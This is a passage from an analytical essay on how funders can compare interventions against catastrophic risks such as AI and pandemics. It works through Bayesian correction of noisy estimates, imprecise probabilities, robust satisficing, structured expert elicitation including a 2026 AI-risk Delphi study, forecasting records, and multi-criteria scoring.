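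Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a view, formed before examining the option, of how good such options tend to be. Benefits per dollar vary by large factors, so let x be the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of an option's true benefit per dollar to the prior median. An option with x = 1 is ten times as good as the median, and one with x = 2 is a hundred times as good.

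Suppose the prior for x is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The analyst's estimate y equals x plus an error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves, so the probability of each x is proportional to

exp(−x² / 2τ²) × exp(−(y − x)² / 2σ²)

This is largest where x/τ² = (y − x)/σ², which gives

corrected estimate = y × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

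The product is also a bell curve, so its peak, mean and median are the same. The rule is Karnofsky's formula, with the prior treated as one of the two models.

If the prior standard deviation is 0.5, 90% of options are within a factor of about 6.6 of the median. A rough model estimates that P is 1,000 times as good as the median, so y = 3. Its error is 1.05 (2.42 on the natural-log scale), the same as for the three multiplied guesses in the earlier example. The multiplier is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.1025), or about 0.185, so the corrected logarithm is 0.55 and the estimate for P shrinks to about 3.6 times the median. A careful study estimates that Q is 100 times as good as the median, with an error of 0.3. Its multiplier is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.735, so the estimate for Q shrinks only to about 29.5 times the median. After correction, the estimate for Q is roughly eight times the estimate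 for P, although it was originally a tenth as large.

If the prior and the assumed errors are right, the corrected figure for the winner is no longer biased upwards, however many options the funder compared. But the correction depends heavily on the prior. The table shows the results if the standard deviation across options is 1 instead of 0.5. It includes the mean benefit as well as the median, because a funder maximizing expected value would use the mean.

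| | P (rough estimate, 1,000 times) | Q (careful estimate, 100 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation 0.5: median | 3.6 | 29.5 |
| Prior standard deviation 0.5: mean | 6.2 | 35 |
| Prior standard deviation 1: median | 27 | 68 |
| Prior standard deviation 1: mean | 107 | 85 |

With the wider prior, P again has the higher expected value. So the funder needs to know how much interventions against catastrophes differ in value, but there is no record of past results to estimate this from.

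*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) argues that most philanthropists can't apply Smith and Winkler's correction because, unlike some companies, they have no long records of predicted and actual results. Its author worked at GiveWell for two and a half years and was mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness analyses for much of that time. Some people suggest treating all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known, but the author replies that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Karnofsky has suggested relying on an intuitive prior that draws on far more experience than anyone could write down. Coverage Critic finds it odd to call this Bayesian if nobody can write the prior down, since anyone who could sketch its curve could do the calculation.

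That is a good objection to precise corrections, but a weaker one to correcting at all. Leaving an estimate alone amounts to assuming an infinitely wide prior, under which an option a million times better than the median is as plausible as one twice as good, and hardly anyone believes that. A funder can also try several priors and see whether the ranking changes, as it does here.

The optimizer's curse supports correcting cost-effectiveness estimates at least as much as it supports relying on qualitative judgement, although it is often used as an argument against cost-effectiveness models. A committee that discusses thirty proposals and backs the one that sounds most exciting has also selected partly for error, but it has no estimate of how large its errors tend to be, so it can't calculate a correction.

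### Effects nobody can foresee

The correction deals with noisy estimates, but it doesn't help when an analyst has left out most of an action's consequences or can't tell whether they are good or bad. Karnofsky expects most of a donation's impact to come from factors he hasn't thought of.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the consequences of our actions. In simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect a good result than a bad one, so it is reasonable to let the possibilities cancel out. Almost anything we do has unpredictable consequences of this kind, such as when holding a door open changes whom a stranger meets, and so who is born. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no principled way to weigh those reasons.

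Interventions against catastrophes usually have some plausible effects that reduce risk and others that increase it. An intervention that could keep civilization going after a nuclear war might also make one more likely if it persuades leaders that a war is survivable. Baum's example is restricting advanced AI, which could prevent a loss of human control but might also deprive people of a technology that would help with other catastrophes. We can't assume that these effects cancel out, because they have different causes and there is no reason for them to be the same size.

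Karnofsky thinks that expert opinion and ordinary moral rules often predict effects nobody has listed, which would be another point in favour of cluster thinking. They may do so over a few years, but we would need centuries of results to know whether they do so over centuries. Advocates of preventing extinction reply instead that survival is one of the few effects sure to last. That is true, but whether survival does more good than harm depends on what the survivors do. Cluelessness is less of a problem for a funder who only counts deaths in the next twenty years, although R might make war more likely well within that period.

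### Ranges of probability and incomplete rankings

If the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, an analyst can use a set of probabilities instead. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities. *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) includes them among the methods it assesses for estimating the chance of human extinction. In one version, evidence that people adapt well to environmental change might support a 30% probability that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% probability that it doesn't, with the other 60% assigned to neither outcome.

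The method can be applied to P and Q under the earlier assumptions that each catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that P removes one thousandth of the AI risk and that Q removes one hundredth of the pandemic risk. If the evidence allows any AI risk from 1% to 30% and any pandemic risk from 1% to 3%, P saves between 1,000 and 30,000 lives in expectation, and Q saves between 10,000 and 30,000. Some of the permitted probabilities favour P and others favour Q, so the method's partial ranking places neither above the other.

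P and Q are not equally good either. An improved team, P+, that costs the same as P and removes a tenth more of the risk would save between 1,100 and 33,000 lives. Although the ranges for P and P+ overlap almost completely, P+ beats P under every permitted probability because the AI risk, whatever it is, is the same for both. But P+ still doesn't beat Q, as it would if P and Q were equally good.

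Critics argue that incomplete rankings permit foolish sequences of choices. A funder might think option P+ is better than P on every view it takes seriously, but that Q is neither better nor worse than either. If it planned to fund P+, it could switch to Q and then to P, because its ranking rules out neither switch, and end up with a worse option than its original plan. A funder that remembers its earlier choices can refuse the second switch, but it then needs a rule that does more than compare the two options in front of it.

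A funder with one grant to make also has to choose between the options. If it picks the one with the best worst case, it will choose Q, whose worst case is 10,000 lives compared with 1,000 for P. That choice depends on where someone set the lower ends of the two ranges. If the evidence were consistent with a pandemic risk as low as 0.05%, Q's worst case would be 500 lives and the funder would choose P. Imprecise probabilities represent weak evidence better than a single estimate does, but setting the limits of a range still requires the judgement that went into a best guess.

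### Good enough in many futures

Another response is to stop looking for the best option. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, in *Tough Enough?* (2022), examine robust satisficing, a norm that some analysts of deep uncertainty recommend. It tells us to choose an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of possible futures. (The procedures that look for low regret, or for options that help in every future, have a similar motive.)

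If 5,000 lives is enough, Q is acceptable at every pandemic risk from 1% to 3%, while P is acceptable only if the AI risk is at least 5%. We can prefer Q without deciding how likely each of these risk figures is.

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two challenges to the norm. One is that it may rely on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. If we raise the standard to 15,000 lives, P is acceptable only when the AI risk is 15% or more. An analyst who spaces the test cases evenly between 1% and 30% finds that P passes in about half of them. One who spaces them by equal ratios (1%, 2%, 4% and so on) finds that it passes in about a fifth. Counting cases treats them as equally likely, even though neither analyst has mentioned probability. To avoid this, we could call one option more robust than another only if it passes wherever the other does, and in some other cases too. But then many options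 can't be compared, which was the difficulty with imprecise probabilities.

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for good enough when they could aim for the best option and still care about robustness. Mogensen and Thorstad look for an answer in decision theory and voting theory. If we think of each possible future as a voter, adding up benefits across futures means weighing one voter's strength of feeling against another's, which is hard to justify without probabilities. Asking only whether each voter approves of an option requires much less, but it ignores how much good the option does beyond the threshold for approval. With a threshold of 5,000 lives, for example, the rule accepts an option that saves 5,001 in every future and rejects one that saves a million in most futures and 4,999 in the rest, and few funders would want to follow it in that case.

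### Cremer and Kemp's objections

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize how researchers use expected-value reasoning to study existential risk. They accept that it is a useful theoretical tool, but argue that researchers apply it where information about probabilities is poorest, and that the resulting numbers make personal judgements look more scientific than they are.

They quote an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future. He concludes that lowering existential risk by 10⁻¹⁸ of a percentage point would do 100 billion times more good than saving a billion people. That would be 10²⁰ lives, but multiplying the quoted figures gives 10³². This error of twelve orders of magnitude doesn't change the conclusion that lowering the risk does far more good, which suggests that the argument depends little on its probabilities.

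When possible benefits are this large, expected value leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which an arbitrarily small chance of a vast outcome outweighs everything else. Cremer and Kemp know of no consistent and practical solution. Defenders of work on AI risk often reply that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny, so the problem doesn't arise. Cremer and Kemp consider this an evasion because it leaves open what to do about other, highly speculative risks. But the reply is fair for someone choosing between P and Q, since a 2% chance of 100 million deaths doesn't raise the problem of fanaticism.

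Cremer and Kemp also object that an expected value calculation has to assume what is valuable, and that a small, unrepresentative group has usually made that assumption. Many researchers in the field count the loss of a huge, technologically advanced future as the main harm of extinction. People who care more about justice or the suffering of those now alive might rank the same interventions differently. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction, to use a wider range of methods, and to let the public deliberate about which risks are worth taking. These changes would affect who chooses the values in the calculation, but the public would still not know how much P reduces the risk.

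One of their practical suggestions is a plausibility threshold, below which a risk would get no significant attention. It is hard to decide where to set the threshold. If a 1% risk could come about in a hundred different ways, each has an average probability of 0.01%, so an analyst could rule the risk out by describing it in enough detail. A threshold may also exclude the wrong risks. Cremer and Kemp complained that researchers were prioritizing AI over better-documented dangers based on speculation. But the forecasters whose predictions have since been scored underestimated AI progress, and a strict threshold might have excluded AI risk when it was easiest to prepare for.

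### When is a number worth having?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, share many of these worries but want to improve the numbers rather than use fewer of them. They argue that people need quantities to set priorities and to judge actions that lower one risk while raising another. They reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found many poorly supported. In 45% of the sources, the estimate rested at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data or a model, and this was true of every source on AI.

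They then rated ten methods on four criteria. Accessibility means how easily a small research group can use the method. These are six of the ten:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | Low | High |
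| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks (linked causes with probabilities) | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Large scientific models, adapted | High | High | High | Very low |

In a reply the same year, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute pointed out that the methods rated as giving better results were also rated as harder to use. The ratings are informal judgements, so this pattern is only as reliable as they are. He also argued that most of the surveyed studies don't measure what they appear to. Beard, Rowe and Fox count an event as an existential catastrophe if it is at least as bad as the collapse of civilization, so an estimate for nuclear war needs both the chance of war and the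 chance that the war would be that severe. Few of the studies had estimated this second probability.

Baum argues more broadly that quantification is worthwhile only when a decision depends on it. Even for nuclear power, he notes in GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, nobody needs to calculate whether the climate benefit outweighs the added risk of war if energy conservation and renewables are clearly preferable. He admits that he and his colleagues have often spent too much time on analysis and too little with decision-makers, who may learn more from the reasoning than from the final figure.

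Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour and accessibility conflict but thought the field could easily improve on both. In their original review, for example, they noted that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and that stating one's assumptions takes almost no effort. Researchers often do neither, which Beard and colleagues thought was largely because experts who admit uncertainty may seem less credible.

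The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. Both sides think poor estimates are common and good ones are expensive. Baum's test is helpful for a government that can do several cheap things at once. Fewer funders than one might hope can use it to justify going without numbers, because paying for P means not paying for Q, and Baum himself says that such choices often need them.

### Does leaving out the number remove the assumption?

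The underlying dispute is whether a funder who declines to give a figure is still relying on one. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom Coverage Critic quotes, holds that people must turn all their uncertainty into a probability in order to act. On this view the number exists whether or not anyone writes it down, much as Rethink Priorities says of implicit models. The former GiveWell analyst disagrees, and describes trying to estimate the chance that anyone will copy a human brain into a computer within the analyst's lifetime. The first thought was 1 in 10,000, the second 1 in 100, and the compromise 1 in 1,000. It is hard to believe that the analyst held any of these estimates before trying to produce one.

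Soares does seem to claim too much. Suppose a funder chooses Q, which it expects to save 20,000 lives, over P, which costs the same. If the funder wants to maximize expected lives saved, it must believe that P would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by less than 0.02 percentage points. It doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 0.01 or 0.0001, so the choice commits it to an upper limit instead of a precise probability. But that limit may still be false, and an expert who knows better can't correct it if the funder never states it.

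People's unaided choices also give some reason to write out the arithmetic. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how people divide resources among several threats when the aim is for humanity to survive them all. People did not find the best division, which is hard to see because the chance of surviving independent threats is a product. With one threat at 90% and another at 10%, the chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Reducing the larger threat by five percentage points raises that chance to 13.5%, while the same reduction in the smaller threat raises it only to 9.5%. When all the risks are small, the two reductions help almost equally, so this mistake would matter less to someone who thinks the dangers are modest.

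Cremer and Kemp similarly prefer Bostrom's open commitment to a technologically advanced future over later definitions that sound neutral but rest on the same commitment without stating it, because readers can reject values they can see. The same reasoning favours stating probabilities. But a published number can also obscure what it measures. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and permanent tyranny.

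Beard and colleagues recommend the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's practice of using one set of terms for how probable something is and another for how confident the panel is in that judgement. A funder could likewise say that P is probably below 0.02 percentage points and that it has low confidence in that judgement.

A funder that follows robust satisficing can reject the limit, because the funder never claimed that Q would save more lives in expectation. It assumes instead that saving 5,000 lives is enough and that its list of futures includes the ones that matter.

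## Structured expert judgement

Most inputs to the models described so far came from people's judgement. A funder can't look up the share of AI risk that P would remove, so it has to ask people who know the subject, and their answers depend partly on how it asks. When experts discuss a question as a group, most tend to drift towards the view of whoever is most senior or confident. People also stay too close to the first number they hear, give ranges that are too narrow, and mean different things by the same words. Analysts have developed structured procedures to reduce these errors, but no procedure can supply knowledge that the experts lack, so a funder also needs to know which parts of a panel's answer it can rely on.

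### From private guesses to a group estimate

The Delphi method relies on anonymity and on the exchange of reasons between rounds. Because answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a famous colleague or defend an earlier answer in public. Exchanging reasons also clears up some disagreements that are only apparent, such as those between experts using different definitions.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer variant that comes largely from conservation science. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes the steps. The organizers recruit a diverse group, whose members investigate the question and privately give a best estimate with a range around it. In the four-step version of this estimate, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how likely the truth is to fall inside the range. Starting with the extremes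 makes people consider how they could be wrong before they settle on a number. The experts then compare their answers, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and privately estimate again. The organizers combine the second estimates mathematically.

IDEA does not aim for consensus within the group. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to identify emerging issues in biological engineering and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

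Suppose five experts estimate what share of the AI risk P would remove, and their first answers are 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. During the discussion, the fifth expert realizes she wrongly assumed that P could legally shut down data centres, and she lowers her estimate to 0.3%. The median is 0.1% in both rounds, but the mean falls from 0.53% to 0.19%. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, as before, the first mean implies that P would save about 53,000 lives, well above Q's 20,000. The second mean implies about 19,000 and the median 10,000, both below Q. Correcting one misunderstanding therefore reverses the ranking based on the mean. In the first round, the ranking also depends on whether the mean or the median is used.

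*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested the method by having 76 participants in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, which researchers could later check. The pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. This is good evidence for using a structured panel instead of a single adviser, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because people who study reefs regularly see how reefs change and can learn from their mistakes.

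### What 272 AI experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied the Delphi method to 24 AI risks, in three online rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

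For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, infrastructure and democracy. Its top three levels for deaths and money were:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
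| Catastrophic | more than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

Experts did this once for business as usual and once for the cost-effective efforts that the study calls "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These are the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The mitigated figure for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade news report on the study.

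| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, a range so narrow that the severity scores give a funder little help in deciding which risk to work on.

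Before revising their answers, experts saw charts of the group's ratings, one another's comments, and summaries of those comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. The survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. The study doesn't report how far the ratings moved between rounds, but its published comments show that some experts changed their minds. One had rated education "minimally" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems, then changed the rating to "highly" after reading the others' comments. Another read the same kind of comments and still thought that companies deploying AI were extremely vulnerable to its failures.

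Experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. They mostly rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. By that standard, experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". For severity, they disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, the figure needed for a cost-effectiveness model.

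### What the percentages measure

The word "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes here. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure American agencies commonly use, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The study's team originally set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. An expert who foresees a $100 billion wave of cybercrime and one who foresees an engineered pandemic could both give weapons and cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe. A funder therefore can't use the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities as the probability of an event that kills 100 million people. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

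The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The study warns against this kind of conclusion because the experts never estimated a joint probability and one event could count under several headings.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of its own paper, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. The full paper qualifies this in a footnote, which describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and adds that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

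The study also cannot show whether AI work should come ahead of work on pandemics or nuclear war, because it covered only AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results, wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI might not have increased the risks but only become associated with them, because people are building it into almost everything. Asking the same panel about risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, with and without AI, would have helped to settle this.

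The study's treatment of mitigations is its biggest limitation for choosing between grants. The team kept its description of mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget, and accepts that the experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who gave a low figure might have been thinking of P, export controls on chips, or a dozen measures at once. The team recommends a separate Delphi on how well particular mitigations would work, which would be far more useful to a funder.

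### A debate that did not converge

Delphi studies depend on people learning from one another's reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gave its participants an unusually good opportunity to do so. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams that mixed the two groups, and the organizers rewarded them for persuading each other.

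The AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament report, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes it as puzzling that the two groups had not converged after "the exchange of millions of words and thousands of forecasts". Discussion can correct a misunderstanding about P's legal powers, but it seems much less effective when one group starts from how AI works and the other from how rarely predicted disasters happen.

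If intervention P removes a fixed share of the extinction risk, it does about eight times as much good by the experts' estimate as by the superforecasters'. Averaging the two estimates would produce a figure that neither group believes, so a funder would do better to run its model with each and see whether the decision changes.

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions, so their scores don't show which group to trust. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, which is a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to accept the experts' 3% estimate, because a catastrophe also requires that safeguards fail and that people can't recover, and none of the resolved questions tested those steps.

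### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress since then. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it, and only slightly.

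Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected faster progress than most of his panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy, and most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now.

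Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for the end of that year were about right on two of five benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Todd's explanation for his own early misses fits this pattern. He says nobody knew at the start of 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between the old and new trends.

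People also tend to be much too sure of their forecasts. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. IDEA's questions are meant to counteract this overconfidence, but a funder should probably still widen the ranges it gets.

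The 2026 Delphi estimates may contain errors in both directions. The figures for dangerous capabilities could be too low if the panel, like most forecasters, expected too little progress. They could also be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Nobody knows which error is larger. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. Convergence Analysis cites another survey of AI experts in which question wording changed the answers so much that the survey's report warned against treating even the averages as an accurate guide.

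### Can experts rank interventions?

Even a perfect forecast of AI risk would not show how much that risk would change if someone funded a given intervention. Estimating that change requires a conditional forecast, and little is known about how well anyone makes these. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because a funder who pays for an intervention never sees what would have happened without it.

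Behavioural scientists can check expert forecasts by testing many interventions at once and comparing the results with the predictions. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives and other treatments would affect people's effort on a dull keyboard task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Non-experts predicted the size of the effects less accurately than the experts but ranked the treatments at least as well.

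Experts don't always rank interventions well, though. Katherine Milkman and colleagues, in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), tested 54 programmes designed to get more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Independent judges failed to predict which would work best. One reason may be that the programmes were hard to tell apart. Fewer than half had a clear effect, and those raised weekly visits by 9% to 27%.

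Panels have done better at judging research. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped to develop IDEA, reports that groups using the protocol accurately predict which scientific findings will replicate. Part of a grant committee's job is similar, since it also has to spot weak evidence and exaggerated claims. But panels predicting replication can look for known warning signs, such as small samples, and nobody has a comparable list for AI response teams.

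### When the order deserves more trust than the numbers

A panel's ranking can survive large errors in its estimates if the errors affect every option equally. Let xᵢ be the base-10 logarithm of option i's true benefit and yᵢ the panel's estimate of it:

yᵢ = xᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here b is an error common to all the options and eᵢ is an error specific to option i. Subtracting one estimate from another removes b, so only the specific errors can change how the options rank.

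Suppose a panel compares two designs for P, one three times as good as the other, and exaggerates AI risk so that both estimates are ten times too high. If the specific errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a log10 scale, or about a factor of two, the panel will still pick the better design about 87% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, a factor of ten, it will do so only 63% of the time. A panel can therefore rank options reliably only if their real differences are large compared with the specific errors, which may not have been true of the gym programmes.

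The common error doesn't cancel when the options address different catastrophes. If the same panel judged pandemics correctly, it would rank P above Q even if Q were three times as good, because the exaggeration would raise only P's estimate. A funder also needs the panel's numbers, however rough, to decide whether any of the options is worth its cost, because a ranking only compares the options with each other.

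The 2026 Delphi study asked only about AI, but different people rated each risk. Specialists may worry most about their own subject, which would produce a different error for each risk. In a separate question, all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The five risks in the table above differ by only 0.05 points in mean severity, and their 95% intervals for catastrophe all overlap. Weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, and dangerous capabilities were in the top five on both lists. A funder therefore has some reason to treat these three as leading concerns, but very little reason to prefer one to another.

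A panel comparing P with Q would need specialists in AI and in pandemics, and each of them would have to rate both options. If both groups ranked the same option first, the funder could have some confidence in the order even if their estimates of lives saved differed widely. If the AI specialists preferred P and the pandemic specialists preferred Q, the overall ranking would depend on how many of each the funder had invited.

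## Scoring against criteria and comparing options in pairs

Panel members who can't agree on how many lives P would save may still be able to rate P from one to five on the seriousness of the problem it addresses, or say whether they would rather fund P or Q. Multi-criteria scoring turns ratings into a result for each option, using weights or pass-fail rules. Pairwise comparison derives a ranking from a series of choices between two options. Both methods are semi-quantitative, so a funder can easily read too much into their results.

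### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often use three criteria to choose which problems to work on. Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* describes them as the scale of a problem, whether proven or plausible solutions exist, and how well funded it already is. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a set of notes on back-of-the-envelope calculations, gives quantitative versions. Importance is the value of making a given amount of progress on the problem. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring, and neglectedness is how much a given sum would add, in proportion, to what people already spend. Their product is the good done per extra dollar:

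(good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / dollars added)

Suppose the world has committed $1 billion to preparing for the pandemic that Q addresses, which causes 2 million deaths in expectation. If a 10% increase in spending would solve 1% of the problem, another $100 million would save 20,000 lives, the same figure as before.

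Without numbers, the criteria leave many comparisons unresolved. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance neglectedness tractability* notes that the qualitative framework can't rank two areas when each is ahead on a different criterion. P, for example, might address a more important problem than R but a less neglected one. Thet​ext also reports Michael Dickens's objection that people sometimes use the framework to select interventions, though it is meant for selecting focus areas. Extra money might do a lot to reduce AI risk even if response teams were useless, so the tractability of the whole problem is weak evidence of how well P would work. Founders Pledge uses the criteria to choose problems and then evaluates solutions separately.

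### Scoring the four options

Suppose a panel sets Dickens's warning aside and rates the four options directly, with five as the best score:

| Option | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Total, equal weights | Total, importance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (AI response team) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| Q (protective equipment) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| R (resilient-food pilot) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
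| S (warning centre) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

R wins with equal weights, and P wins when importance has more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the other criteria. Q wins if, for example, importance and tractability each have three times the weight of neglectedness, with 27 points to R's 26 and P's 25. If we treat all possible sets of weights as equally likely, R comes first in about 56% of cases, P in 30% and Q in 15%.

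S can never come first, because R is at least as good on every criterion. Analysts say that R dominates S. But a funder shouldn't discard S yet, because the scores don't include cost and S might be much cheaper.

The effect of doubling a weight depends on what the points stand for. If every point stands for the same multiple, such as ten, adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the three quantities in the formula above, and equal weights are correct. Doubling the weight on importance would then square it, which makes no sense in an estimate of good done per dollar. The double weight would be correct if a point of importance stood for a factor of 100 and a point on the other criteria for a factor of ten. Unless the panel has agreed what its points stand for, nobody can tell whether the extra weight corrects the scale or expresses a preference for working on big problems.

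Adding scores also lets high scores on some criteria make up for a fatal weakness on another. An option with scores of 5, 1 and 5 would tie with P and Q on 11, even if a 1 for tractability means nobody can do anything about the problem. A pass-fail minimum for tractability would exclude such an option.

### What careful scoring requires

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which is mainly for British officials, describes a more rigorous version. It uses a weighted sum,

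V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where each v is an option's value on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and the weights w add up to 1.

Subject experts first record how each option performs, using objective evidence where they can. The people responsible for the decision then judge how much that performance is worth. In the guide's example of a crisis-response service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

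The decision-makers set the weights by comparing "swings". They ask how much it matters to go from the worst level to the best on each criterion, rather than how important the criterion sounds. Safety, for example, should have little weight if all the options are about equally safe.

A weighted sum also requires that how people trade off two criteria doesn't depend on a third. The guide advises analysts to notice when someone asked for a preference answers "it depends". Someone trading off importance against neglectedness might well say this, since neither matters much if the problem is intractable.

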